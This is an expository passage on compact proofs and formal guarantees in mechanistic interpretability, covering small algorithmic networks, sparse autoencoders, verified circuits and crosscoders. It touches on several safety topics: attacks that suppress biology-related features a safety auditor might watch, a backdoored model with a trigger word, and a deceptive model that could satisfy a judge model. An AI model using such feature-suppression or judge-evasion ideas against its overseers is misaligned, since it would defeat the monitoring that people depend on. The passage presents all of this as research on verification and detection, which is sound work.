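To answer this question with numbers, Gross and colleagues measure understanding by what they call unexplained dimensionality, the number of free values needed to describe the network's behavior given the proof's structural assumptions. Brute force assumes no structure, so it treats the network as an unknown function from 16,777,216 sequences to 64 output scores each, which has about a billion (2³⁰) free values. The cubic proof assumes that the network consists of five tables, which together have 12,800 entries, or about 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs have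 about 2¹³ or 2¹² free values.

Shorter proofs therefore leave less unexplained, but this is weak evidence that they need more understanding. The measure counts whatever a proof checks by enumeration, so it is bound to be related to the amount of checking. Most of the pattern also comes from the differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs. The main sub-cubic strategies all take about 2²¹ or 2²² operations, and the ones that leave the least unexplained are not consistently the shortest. The 102 strategies are also not independent, since 100 of them combine one of five ways to handle the direct path, one of ten ways to handle the attention noise, and a choice of whether to use the mean+diff trick.

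The individual proofs are more persuasive. Gross and colleagues could shorten the work on the attention table because they knew it was nearly rank one. They could not do the same for the copying table, and they do not fully understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions. Because every sub-cubic proof still multiplies out the copying table, savings elsewhere barely affect the total, and the proofs are all about the same length in practice.

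We can also learn something about the network from a short proof. Replacing each row of the direct-path table with the average row hardly changes the bound, so the direct path must do nearly the same thing whatever the last number is. But Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

The proofs also contain less understanding than the explanation that inspired them. Most of the insight they use has the form "this table varies more in one direction than in the other". Even the rank-one proofs, which use the 64 column numbers, don't rely on those numbers rising steadily, which is the most informative fact about the algorithm. Gross and colleagues note that an automated search for short proofs therefore need not discover it. The straight-line proof for the two-ReLU network was a more extreme case. Gross told Filan that finding reasonably short proofs is "understanding-complete",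 but his networks support the weaker claim that people found understanding necessary for the proofs they wrote.

Gross and colleagues also asked whether a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound when proof length stays the same. The attention table is closer to rank one in some of the 151 networks than in others, so the rank-one explanation fits some networks better. They compared each network's bound with the ratio between the strengths of its two strongest components. For the strategy with the clearest trend, the best-fitting line was

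bound ÷ true accuracy = 0.44 + 0.00020 × ratio

with an R² of 0.41, meaning that the line accounts for 41% of the variation between networks. The effect is modest. The ratio has a standard deviation of 130, and an increase of that size raises the bound by less than 3 percentage points. For the networks with longer inputs or a larger vocabulary, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. The direction of the trend is also unsurprising, because this strategy uses the strength of the strongest leftover component as its bound on the noise. If that component is weaker, the bound on accuracy should be higher.

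Across all the strategies, proofs that use more understanding tend to give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues explain this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses in the combined data. Among proofs of similar length, better explanations give better bounds. But the proofs that use the most understanding are also the shortest, and a very short description of a network nearly always leaves something out. An engineer with enough compute for the cubic proof should use it, even though the sub-cubic proof reflects a deeper analysis.

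### How complete the proofs are

By the standards set out earlier, these proofs are closer to Appel and Haken's than to a formal proof. Gross told Filan that Q was done with pen and paper and that C was written in PyTorch, an ordinary software library for neural networks. He said that both could be done in a proof assistant but that neither was. The argument for the cubic proof is written out in detail. But 100 of the 102 strategies rest on the theorem that the sub-cubic program is sound, and the only published argument for that theorem is a one-line sketch, an instruction to apply the preceding results.

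Brute force can catch a mistake that pushes a bound above the true accuracy, but not one that makes a bound too high while leaving it below the true accuracy. The earlier version of the paper reported average bounds of 0.985 for the cubic proof and 0.832 for the sub-cubic one, compared with 0.953 and 0.702 in the final version. All four are below the true accuracy of 0.9992, so brute force cannot show whether the earlier bounds were valid. The change need not mean that they were wrong, but a formal proof of Q would have settled the question. Writing one would be a small job compared with what AI systems formalized in 2026.

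Gross and colleagues also define a proof to include the record of C's run, but they published code and stored results without any such records. This omission matters less because anyone can run C again, and checking a record would take about as long as producing it.

Rounding is a more serious omission. Q concerns real numbers, while both C and the network use floating-point arithmetic. Gross and colleagues identify two missing bounds, one on how much rounding can change C's result and another on how much it can change the network's accuracy. Subtracting both from b would give a guarantee about the network as it runs in floating point. They expect that existing methods can supply these bounds, but they leave that work for later.

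Finding these proofs can take far more work than checking them, and the work of finding them does not count toward their length. The table of gaps is the clearest example, because C only has to store the table and confirm that each gap works, while the straightforward way to find the gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof. Similarly, when a matrix is split into components, Gross and colleagues count only the work of checking that the split is right. For any one of the four-number networks, producing the short proof therefore took more work than brute force would have.

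The effort is worthwhile if people can reuse the results. After Gross and colleagues worked out the strategies for one network, they could apply them to the other 150 and to networks with inputs too long for brute force, because all the networks had learned nearly the same algorithm. They don't know whether the approach can work for large models, and they say this depends largely on whether mechanistic interpretability can.

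Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about networks, but became a way to grade explanations because such proofs are so hard to get. A better explanation of a network should allow a shorter proof, a tighter bound, or both.

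## Using proofs to judge rival explanations: modular addition and group operations

In 2023 and 2024, two research teams published seemingly conflicting explanations of the same kind of small network. Each team had found real patterns in the weights. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) compared explanations by how much each one helped them prove about the networks' accuracy. Using their own explanation, they proved an accuracy near 100% for about half of the networks, but they could prove nothing from the older explanation they tested in the same way.

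### Two accounts of the same networks

A regular tetrahedron has 24 symmetries, the rotations and reflections that leave it looking the same. Each one rearranges the four corners, and every possible rearrangement comes from exactly one symmetry. Doing one symmetry after another always gives one of the 24. A group is a set of operations that combine this way and can all be undone.

The networks receive two members of a group, x and y, and should learn to output the result of doing y first and then x. Wu and colleagues worked mainly with the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects, which are also the symmetries of a four-dimensional tetrahedron. There are 14,400 possible pairs, and the networks trained on 40% of them. Each network has a single layer of 128 ReLUs. Each ReLU adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and its output raises or lowers the score of each possible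 answer.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed the first account in 2023. Each symmetry of a tetrahedron can be written as a 3-by-3 matrix, so that combining two symmetries means multiplying their matrices. Such a set of matrices is called a representation, and it is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. They found that the numbers in each ReLU are weighted sums of the matrix entries of one irreducible representation. They concluded that the network turns x and y into matrices, multiplies them, and picks the answer that matches the product. But they did not explain how a layer of ReLUs multiplies matrices.

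Stander and colleagues proposed a different account in 2024. Six of the tetrahedron's symmetries move corner 1 to corner 2, and such a set is called a coset. They found that a ReLU's numbers are nearly constant within certain cosets. In their account, each ReLU tests whether the combined operation belongs to a particular coset. If it does, the two numbers cancel and the ReLU outputs roughly zero. If not, the ReLU can raise the scores of the answers outside that coset, and many such tests together single out the right answer. Wu and colleagues object that this account also fits networks that would perform badly. For example, the two numbers might nearly cancel for many operations outside the coset too.

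In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call the two proposed mechanisms mutually inconsistent and use the case to argue that the field needs better ways to choose between explanations.

### How the two patterns fit together

Wu and colleagues found that each ReLU corresponds to a pair of points. In a network trained on the symmetries of a tetrahedron, the points recovered from the weights are themselves the corners of a tetrahedron. The ReLUs also share one direction in space, and it helps to think of a corner's position along that direction as its height. The ReLU for corners p and q then computes

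ReLU(height of x⁻¹p − height of yq)

where yq is the corner to which y moves q, and x⁻¹p is the corner that x moves to p. If the combined operation moves q to p, these are the same corner, so the heights cancel and the ReLU outputs zero. If they are different corners and the first is higher, the ReLU lowers the score of every answer that moves q to p, relative to the other answers.

A ReLU penalizes only moves that the combined operation does not make, so the right answer never receives such a penalty. Every wrong answer z receives at least one from the four ReLUs that could penalize it, one for each corner q. The input to each ReLU is the height of x⁻¹zq minus the height of yq. As q runs through the four corners, so do x⁻¹zq and yq, so the four differences add up to zero. Provided the corners all have different heights, the differences are not all zero, because z moves at least one corner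 to the wrong place. At least one difference is therefore positive, and that ReLU penalizes z.

This account explains both earlier patterns. Matrix entries appear in the weights because matrices move the corners. The number that depends on x is constant within cosets because it is the same for all operations that move the same corner to p. Wu and colleagues proved that one set of numbers in one ReLU has the new form exactly when it has both older patterns. The earlier teams had missed how the ReLUs work together. Every pair of corners needs a ReLU, with equal total weight and a shared direction.

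### What each account could prove

To test their account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a list of labels assigning each ReLU to its points.

1. Build an ideal network that fits the labels exactly.
2. Compute the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer in the ideal network.
3. Bound how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
4. Count the pairs x and y for which the lead is larger than this possible difference.

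The explanation saves work in the second step because the ideal network's symmetry makes the lead the same for all 14,400 pairs, so the program runs that network only once. The labels don't have to be correct for the bound to be valid, since no labels can push it above the true accuracy. Bad labels give an ideal network that performs poorly or differs greatly from the real one, and either problem lowers the bound.

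The program for the coset account averages the weights within each coset and uses the worst case for anything the account does not specify. In the ideal networks it builds, the right answer has a lead, but the possible difference from the real network is always larger than that lead. Wu and colleagues did not write a program for the matrix account alone, which treats the ReLUs as a black box.

| Explanation used | Average bound on accuracy | Average running time |
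|---|---|---|
| None (run every pair) | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported |
| Pairs of points | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The average bound across the 100 networks was 50.4%, but 45 had a bound of at least 95%, and most of the rest had a bound of about 0%. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks work differently. In some, the shared direction varies between ReLUs, and in others, some pairs of points have no ReLU. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average bound was 91.7%. All 100 networks have both of the older patterns, so checking for those patterns alone would not have revealed the difference.

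The new account failed to fit 48% of the networks trained on the tetrahedron's symmetries and 78% of those trained on the 60 rotations of an icosahedron.

Stander and colleagues had tested their account in a more usual way, by changing parts of a network and watching what happened. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller groups from which to make useful cosets, so the coset account cannot be right for these networks. The results were similar anyway:

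| Change to the network | Accuracy, rearrangements of five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the numbers for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

These experiments could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was little evidence for it. A proof has the opposite weakness, since a bound near 100% is strong evidence for the explanation behind it, but a bound of 0% may only mean that the error estimates were too loose. Wu and colleagues admit that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset program may have been stronger than necessary.

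### Modular addition: a layer that computes an area

Addition modulo 59 works like a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had worked out most of the method that small transformers learn for it. The network places the inputs a and b on a circle at angles ka and kb, for a few values of k called frequencies. One common type of network then averages the two points, which gives a point in the direction k(a + b)/2 or directly opposite. The network needs twice that angle, k(a + b), to score the possible answers. The ReLU layer doubles the angle, but researchers had confirmed this only by running the layer on every input and did not know how the layer did it.

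Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that each ReLU has an input angle, φ, and an output angle almost exactly twice as large. The input angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. The layer's sum over ReLUs therefore approximates an integral around the whole circle:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The right side is largest when c, the candidate answer, equals a + b. The integral is the area under a curve, and each ReLU adds one rectangle to an estimate of that area. The ReLU's input angle determines where the network measures the curve's height, and its weights determine the rectangle's width.

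The estimate is imperfect because a rectangle has a flat top and the curve does not. To bound the error, Yip and colleagues use the fact that the curve's slope is never more than 2. At a distance d from a ReLU's input angle, the rectangle's height is therefore wrong by at most 2d. Adding this up over all the rectangles gives a bound that depends only on their positions and widths, and not on a, b or c. One pass through the 512 ReLUs thus covers all 3,481 input pairs and every possible answer. (The bound applies to the absolute-value part of ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The other part is linear, so a proof can handle it separately and cheaply.)

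For the network they studied most closely, the errors as a percentage of the integral's average size were:

| Frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

A bound below 100% shows that the integral accounts for some of what the layer does, but these bounds are 11 to 16 times the actual error. Where rectangles crowd together next to a gap, the errors partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues know of no quick way to prove how much they cancel. Uneven spacing makes the bound larger. The same formula would give a bound of only about 20% for frequency 12 if the ReLUs were evenly spaced.

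The proof also covers only the layer's output. It does not show that the network gives the right answers, but running the network on all 3,481 input pairs easily does.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every ReLU had the same main frequency for its input and output. These 100 networks gave 358 pairs of network and frequency, and the actual error was below 10% for 295 of the pairs. For those 295, the median bound on the error was 40%, compared with 85% from a cruder method.

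Yip and colleagues also explained how these networks get the right answer when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. Their average is then close to the center, so the signal for the right answer should be weak. But most ReLUs also carry a second, weaker signal at twice their main frequency, and it supports the right answer in exactly these cases. The team found this by studying the weights further, not from the bound.

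### What the score measures

Gross, who advised the work on groups and on modular addition, told Filan that one reason to want proofs is that they give a powerful AI system a target it cannot game. His example was an OpenAI project in which one language model labeled another's neurons. A label can sound right, but it is hard to tell how much it explains. If the system instead has to produce a proof about the network, a plausible but empty label will not shorten the proof or tighten the bound. This argument seems right as long as the checker is sound.

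A more serious problem is that a low score may reflect a weak proof rather than a bad explanation. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound their networks' loss, a measure that takes into account how confident a network is in the right answer. They used the same explanation they had used to prove accuracies near 100%, but got no meaningful bound. The explanation was no worse than before, so the failure must have come from the way they bounded the errors. The score therefore always depends on both the explanation and the skill of the person who wrote the proof. The labels also depend partly on luck, because the search for them includes an unreliable clustering step. Wu and colleagues ran the search several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound.

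Gross divides the work into two tasks, explaining how an ideal network would get the right answer and showing that the real network is close to the ideal one. He finds the second task fiddly and lacking in insight, but says the methods he developed for the largest-of-four networks worked unchanged for groups and modular addition. He agrees with Filan's comparison to science, where a statistical test is much the same whatever the hypothesis. If researchers settled on a standard way to bound errors, a difference between two scores would be better evidence about the explanations. At present, a comparison is fair only if someone has tried equally hard to get a good bound from each explanation. Wu and colleagues wrote both programs they compared, one of them for their own theory.

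### Short proofs and explanatory proofs

A high score does not guarantee that the proof explains anything to a person. Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, note that it is unclear whether people can understand the proofs that network verifiers produce, and develop methods for extracting insights from those proofs. Philosophers of mathematics have long asked why some proofs explain their theorems while others only show that they are true.

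Mark Steiner proposed in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, so that changing the property shows how the theorem changes. An explanatory proof that √2 is irrational, for example, also shows why √3 is irrational and √4 is not.

Marc Lange argued in 2014 that when a result has a striking feature, such as a symmetry, an explanatory proof traces it to a similar feature of the problem. One of his examples uses a calculator's keypad. Type any row, column or main diagonal of the digits 1 to 9 forward and then backward, as in 123321 or 357753. All sixteen numbers made this way are divisible by 37. Dividing each of them by 37 proves this but makes it look like a coincidence. A better proof notes that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they have the form a, a + d, a + 2d. The number is then

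1221 × (91a + 10d)

and 1221 is 33 × 37. This proof treats all sixteen numbers alike because of something they have in common.

Running a network on every input is like doing the sixteen divisions. The argument about the ideal group network is much closer to what Lange wants, since it uses the symmetry of the task to show that the right answer leads by the same margin for every pair. It also does fairly well on Steiner's test, because it still works if one replaces the tetrahedron with its four-dimensional version.

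The other half of the proof, which bounds the distance between the real and ideal weights, is not explanatory in either sense. It takes most of the computation because the program runs the ideal network only once, while the work of bounding the errors grows with the square of the group's size. The running time, which is supposed to be used to judge the explanation, therefore mostly reflects this half of the proof.

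Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a broader view. They collect the qualities that several schools in the philosophy of science look for in an explanation, and rate four approaches to interpreting networks by how well they take these qualities into account. (Jaburi also worked on the group networks.) One quality is that an explanation should be hard to vary, which they define as being at a local maximum of

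log(accuracy) − complexity

Here "accuracy" means how probable the observed data are if the explanation is true. Someone can nearly always patch a bad explanation to cover a case that doesn't fit, but the patch adds complexity, which would usually make a compact proof longer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity, and because a useful bound generally requires a causal account of the network. They rate compact proofs only moderately on appealing to general laws. They also say researchers have not agreed on how to define simplicity, which is a considerable gap because proof length is supposed to measure it.

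Another quality on their list is fruitfulness, which includes being useful beyond the original problem. The group networks provide an example. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that networks learn one representation with 4-by-4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. In the account of Wu and colleagues, the first needs at least 5 points and the second at least 10. Every pair of points needs a ReLU, so the first takes at least 25 of the 128 available ReLUs and the second at least 100. Across all the representations, the fewer points a representation needs, the more often networks learn it. This is good evidence for the account, but the proof score ignores it because it does not shorten the proof or tighten the bound for any network.

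### Later work on compact proofs

In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi listed a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross called *Fine-tuning neural networks to match their interpretation*. As the title suggests, it takes up Gross's idea of training a network further to fit its explanation more closely. This would suit someone who wants a network with a guarantee. Using it to test explanations would need care, because the training changes the network that the explanation was originally about.

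Every proof so far needed a person to work out a strategy for one kind of task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), another paper in this line of work, describes a way to avoid that. A crosscoder is a separate small network trained to describe the activations in many layers at once, as a combination of a few features from a long list. The proof starts by assuming that this description is exact, then bounds the error one layer at a time:

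error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

where K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 in every layer, ten layers could magnify an early error about a thousand times. Part of the new error comes from interactions, where several features together have an effect that is not the sum of their separate effects.

For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the errors were too large to prove anything about the model as a whole, as Gross had predicted to Filan. The bounds were informative only for individual ReLU-type layers. But the interaction term was useful by itself. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at each neuron supplied on average 30% of the total input from all features. Penalizing interactions during training raised this to 80%, but also raised the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about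 20%. With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full crosscoder recovered, compared with 10% without a penalty.

Other researchers want to grade explanations without proofs. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) score explanations by faithfulness and complexity, and look for ways to rewrite a network into simpler parts without changing what it computes. Simplifying a network in this way differs from shortening a proof about it. Gross pointed out that a crosscoder can be larger than the network it describes and still shorten the proof, if each input uses only a few of its features. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) supported the largest-of-four work but considers proofs about large networks unworkable in the long run. It has proposed a method called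 surprise accounting to score explanations that are not proofs.

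## Guarantees about parts of language models

Researchers could run most of the networks in the last two sections on every possible input. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that, and the guarantees people have so far derived from its internals cover one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff (2026) believe that the guarantees in their paper, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, are the first of this kind.

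### Networks that stand in for a layer

When researchers report that part of a language model responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, they have usually observed this in a second network trained to imitate part of the model. They use a second network because a typical neuron in a language model responds to many unrelated things. The second network has many more neurons, only a few of which are active at once. Ladner and Althoff call it an interpretable replacement network. Its neurons are called features, and another language model labels each feature by summarizing the texts that activate it.

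One common kind, the sparse autoencoder, takes the model's activations at one point in the model and is trained to reproduce them. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the output of one of the model's dense layers from that layer's input. In GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, each word's activations are 768 numbers, and the replacement networks have 24,576 features.

A safety auditor might block a request if the active features have labels about, say, growing pathogens. Ladner and Althoff tested whether such features stay active under small rewordings. One of their examples is a request about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment available online. In Google's Gemma 2, four of the eight strongest features at the word "culture" have biological labels, including one about mold growth. Ladner and Althoff searched the region spanned by the activations from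 swaps such as "somebody" for "someone", looking for the point that most suppressed the biological features. At that point, all four dropped out of the top eight.

This does not show that writing "somebody" would fool the auditor, because the region contains points that no sentence produces. In the main experiments, the region is a box in which each activation can take any value between its lowest and highest across the rewordings. If one wording gives the activations (0, 0) and another gives (1, 1), the box also contains (1, 0).

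The next table shows the results of similar searches in five models, averaged across layers. Overlap compares the top-20 feature lists from before and after the attack. It is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two lists that share 14 features have an overlap of 14/26, or 0.54.

| Model | Autoencoder, one word replaced | Autoencoder, sentence rephrased | Transcoder, one word replaced | Transcoder, sentence rephrased |
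|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.20 | Not tested | Not tested |

### Bounding the difference

Since a failed attack proves nothing, Ladner and Althoff also define a property that a verifier can prove. A replacement is δ-equivalent to a layer on a set of activations if, for every point h in the set and every output number i,

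|layer(h)ᵢ − replacement(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ

For an autoencoder, "layer(h)" is just h, since the autoencoder is supposed to reproduce its input.

The proof joins the two networks into one that outputs their difference, then bounds that output with straight lines. Suppose the layer outputs x and the replacement outputs 0.9 × (ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)), which equals 0.9x. For x between −1 and 1, the true difference is at most 0.1. Bounding the two networks separately only shows that the difference is at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Bounding the joined network with straight lines gives a tighter result. This method writes ReLU(x) as x/2 plus an error between 0 and 0.5, and ReLU(−x) as −x/2 plus another error in the same range. The linear parts mostly cancel, leaving at most 0.1, and the errors add at most 0.45, for a bound of 0.55. The two errors are always equal and would also cancel, but the method treats them as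 unrelated.

With 24,576 features, such errors can add up to a lot. The calculation takes little compute because the linear parts of all the features combine into a single 768-by-768 matrix. The median time for one sentence and one layer was about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. An attack that looks for the largest difference gives a lower limit on the worst case, so the true value lies between that limit and the calculated upper limit.

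For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the verified difference was typically below 1, about as much as the attacks could change the model's own activations. The results got much worse in later layers, where Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features can support meaningful interpretations. A loose verifier can't fully explain this, because the attacks also found larger differences there. Transcoders generally did worse than autoencoders, since imitating a computation is harder than copying an input.

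Some designs are also harder to verify. Llama's autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features. When the box covered full rephrasings of a sentence, the verifier could not determine whether 131,037 of the features would be on or off.

### Retraining the replacement

Ladner and Althoff then trained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder further, penalizing the largest difference the verifier could not rule out. This lowered the verified bound by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which should make the features easier to read, but left the autoencoder somewhat less accurate on the original sentences. They also report that the volume of possible errors shrank by a factor of about 10⁷⁷⁹, which is the same 90% improvement compounded across 768 dimensions.

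The bound is still weak in absolute terms. Its median after retraining was about 50, and for a quarter of the sentences it was above 870. For a typical sentence, every activation in the box was within about 0.7 of the middle of its range, so the guarantee allows an error roughly 70 times as large as the changes it covers.

A second experiment used boxes of the same size for every sentence:

| Largest change to each activation | Median bound before retraining | Median bound after retraining |
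|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

For the smallest box, retraining made the bound worse, probably because it reduced the autoencoder's accuracy. The bounds also grow much faster than the boxes, because the verifier must account for the worst case across many features at once. The same problem ruined the shortest proofs about the largest-of-four networks.

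The verifier can also prove that particular features stay among the top 20. It compares the lowest value a feature can take in the box with the highest value each other feature can take. If fewer than 20 others can exceed that lowest value, the feature must stay in the top 20. Only 2 or 3 of the original top 20 pass this test, even after retraining.

Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-word prediction for 21% of the minor rewordings. That is a reasonable explanation for part of the result, since an accurate stand-in for a fragile model should have fragile features. Loose bounds probably explain some of the rest. The verifier's bounds allowed any of about 5,600 features to be active somewhere in an average box, compared with 14 for the original sentence.

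### From one layer to a whole model

Ladner and Althoff built the boxes in these proofs from a sample of rewordings. They ran the model on the sample, recorded the activations at each layer, and drew a box around them. A rewording missing from the sample could produce activations outside the box, and the guarantee would not apply to it.

Ladner and Althoff propose connecting the layers by having a verifier prove, for each block of the model, that every input in that block's box leads to an output in the next block's box. The first box would contain all the allowed rewordings, so the chain would cover everything the model does with them. The boxes are currently too small for this, and the one at layer 6 would need to be about five times as wide. In the table above, widening the box by that factor, from 0.1 to 0.5, raised the retrained autoencoder's bound from 95 to about 18,000. They suggest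 spending more time on verification or retraining the language model itself to be less sensitive. Retraining looks more promising, although the guarantee would then apply to a different model.

The theorem concerns only the numbers that the replacement outputs. Even a perfect bound would not show that its features are labeled correctly, and nobody has proved that they are. For example, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, a network with two features for each activation can copy any input exactly. This network would be δ-equivalent with δ = 0, yet its 1,536 features would show only which activations are positive and which are negative. Requiring that few features be active rules out this network, but not every uninformative one. Ladner and Althoff cite research in which autoencoders trained on random, untrained language models received labels that scored about as well as those for trained models.

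### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers can also study the original network instead of a replacement by looking for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that is enough to produce some behavior. They usually test a proposed circuit on sample inputs by ablating all the other parts, often by setting them to zero. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces these tests with proofs, but only for small vision networks.

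They define three kinds of guarantee. The first is that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's for every input in a region around the given images. To prove it, they run the circuit and the network side by side on the same input and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference. The second guarantee concerns the parts outside the circuit. Setting those parts to zero may give them a value they never take in practice, so the verifier allows them any values that inputs in a region could produce.

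Their basic algorithm starts from the whole network and tries removing one part at a time, leaving it out only if the verifier can still prove the guarantee. This table compares that algorithm with a version that uses samples instead of the verifier, for the first kind of guarantee. A part is a neuron for the digits and an image filter for the rest.

| Images | Average parts in circuit, sampled | Average parts in circuit, proved | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
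|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The proved circuits all hold throughout the region by construction, but most circuits found by sampling do not. Adding only one to three parts was enough, on average, to make them hold. Circuits found by setting the other parts to zero or to their average values did somewhat better on the second guarantee, but 37% to 67% of them still failed it.

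The third kind of guarantee is that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary, which can mean several things. In a simplified version of an example from Hadad and colleagues, a network adds up five parts that compute x, y, −y, x − y and y − x, for a total of x. The circuit made of x, y and −y gives the same total. Removing any one of its parts changes the total, but removing both y and −y does not. In the circuit made of y and x − y, no part or group of parts can be removed, but x alone is a smaller circuit that gives the same total. Hadad and colleagues give algorithms for progressively stronger versions of minimality, and the strongest takes the longest.

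The example also shows a limit of the first two guarantees. The variable x alone reproduces the network exactly, and so does the pair y and x − y, so proving that a circuit is sufficient does not show which explanation is better. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger models as verifiers improve. But the greedy algorithm needs a separate proof for each part it tries to remove, so it will always be limited to smaller models than a verifier can handle in a single proof.

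### From a crosscoder to a proof

Gross hoped to cover a whole language model by using a crosscoder, which describes all the layers with one list of features. He explained the plan to Filan while his team was still working on it:

1. Run the model on the whole dataset and record which features are active, and how strongly, for each piece of text. This is expensive, but it counts as finding the proof.
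2. Use the recorded features to reconstruct the last layer, and calculate how well the model would perform if the reconstruction were exact.
3. Reconstruct the first layer in the same way and measure how far it is from the real inputs.
4. Bound how much that error can grow on its way through the model.

Doing the last step separately for every piece of text would save no computation. Gross wanted to send each feature through the model by itself and then bound how much each pair of features interferes, so the work would depend on the number of pairs instead of the amount of text. He said he had not checked whether this takes less computation than running a large model on all the text.

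His team's paper, *Interactions between crosscoder features*, supports the plan in principle, but the resulting bound is useless for the whole model, as the previous section explained. This is partly because the worst-case reasoning is loose, but also because the crosscoder describes the last layer poorly. Its reconstruction there preserved only 13% of the performance that would be lost by deleting the layer's features, compared with more than 90% in the first layer. A proof based on that description couldn't show that the model performs well, however tight the error bounds were. The team also has a complete formula for interactions in the ReLU-type layers, but still needs one for attention and for the steps that rescale activations.

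The measure of interaction may be useful even without a proof. In a small model trained to print a hostile phrase whenever a trigger word appeared, features interacted unusually strongly at the trigger, even though the crosscoder had never seen text containing it. This could help someone notice hidden behavior, but it guarantees nothing about a model whose interactions look normal.

### Choosing what to prove

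Even if these methods eventually cover a whole language model, someone will still have to choose what to prove about it. The properties that can be proved so far are that two functions are close on a given set, or that a network is accurate on a given distribution. People who worry about language models want other guarantees, such as that a model does not deceive its users or cause harm, but neither of these has an accepted formal statement.

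Specifying that a language model must not write false or deceptive sentences is harder than formalizing a theorem in Lean, because people agree on what a theorem should mean before they translate it. A specification for a network relates its inputs to its outputs, and a language model's output is a score for each possible next word. But whether the resulting sentence is false or deceptive depends on facts that are not in the inputs or outputs: the state of the world and, for deception, also what the model represents as true and what the reader will come to believe.

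Gross thinks choosing the property to prove is much less of a problem than finding the proof. He suggested using a weak substitute: for every input text up to a certain length, a second model that reads the first model's reply does not judge it to be, say, instructions for making a bomb. This statement is precise because both models are fixed functions. Gross says the second model need not be very trustworthy, because a sufficiently short proof would reveal which parts of the first model matter for safety. People could then study those parts to learn whether the first model's answers are good or only look good.

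He compared this to proving that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print". A proof of even this seemingly trivial property rules out every attack that lets someone run any code on the computer, because such an attacker could also print documents.

The browser comparison is weaker than it seems. An attacker who takes over a browser can make it print, so a proof about printing also covers takeovers. But a model that deceives people may never produce anything the judge objects to, particularly if training has rewarded it for satisfying similar judges, and the theorem would then be true of a deceptive model. Gross's argument therefore depends on people learning from the proof, which makes it an argument for understanding more than for the guarantee. Filan responded that if a compact proof would accomplish so much, he had become more pessimistic about getting one. Gross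 thought this pessimism was warranted. He does not expect proofs about deployed language models unless developers first change the models to make them easier to understand.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal puts the missing facts about the world into the theorem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) would add three components to AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a bound on the probability that it does not.

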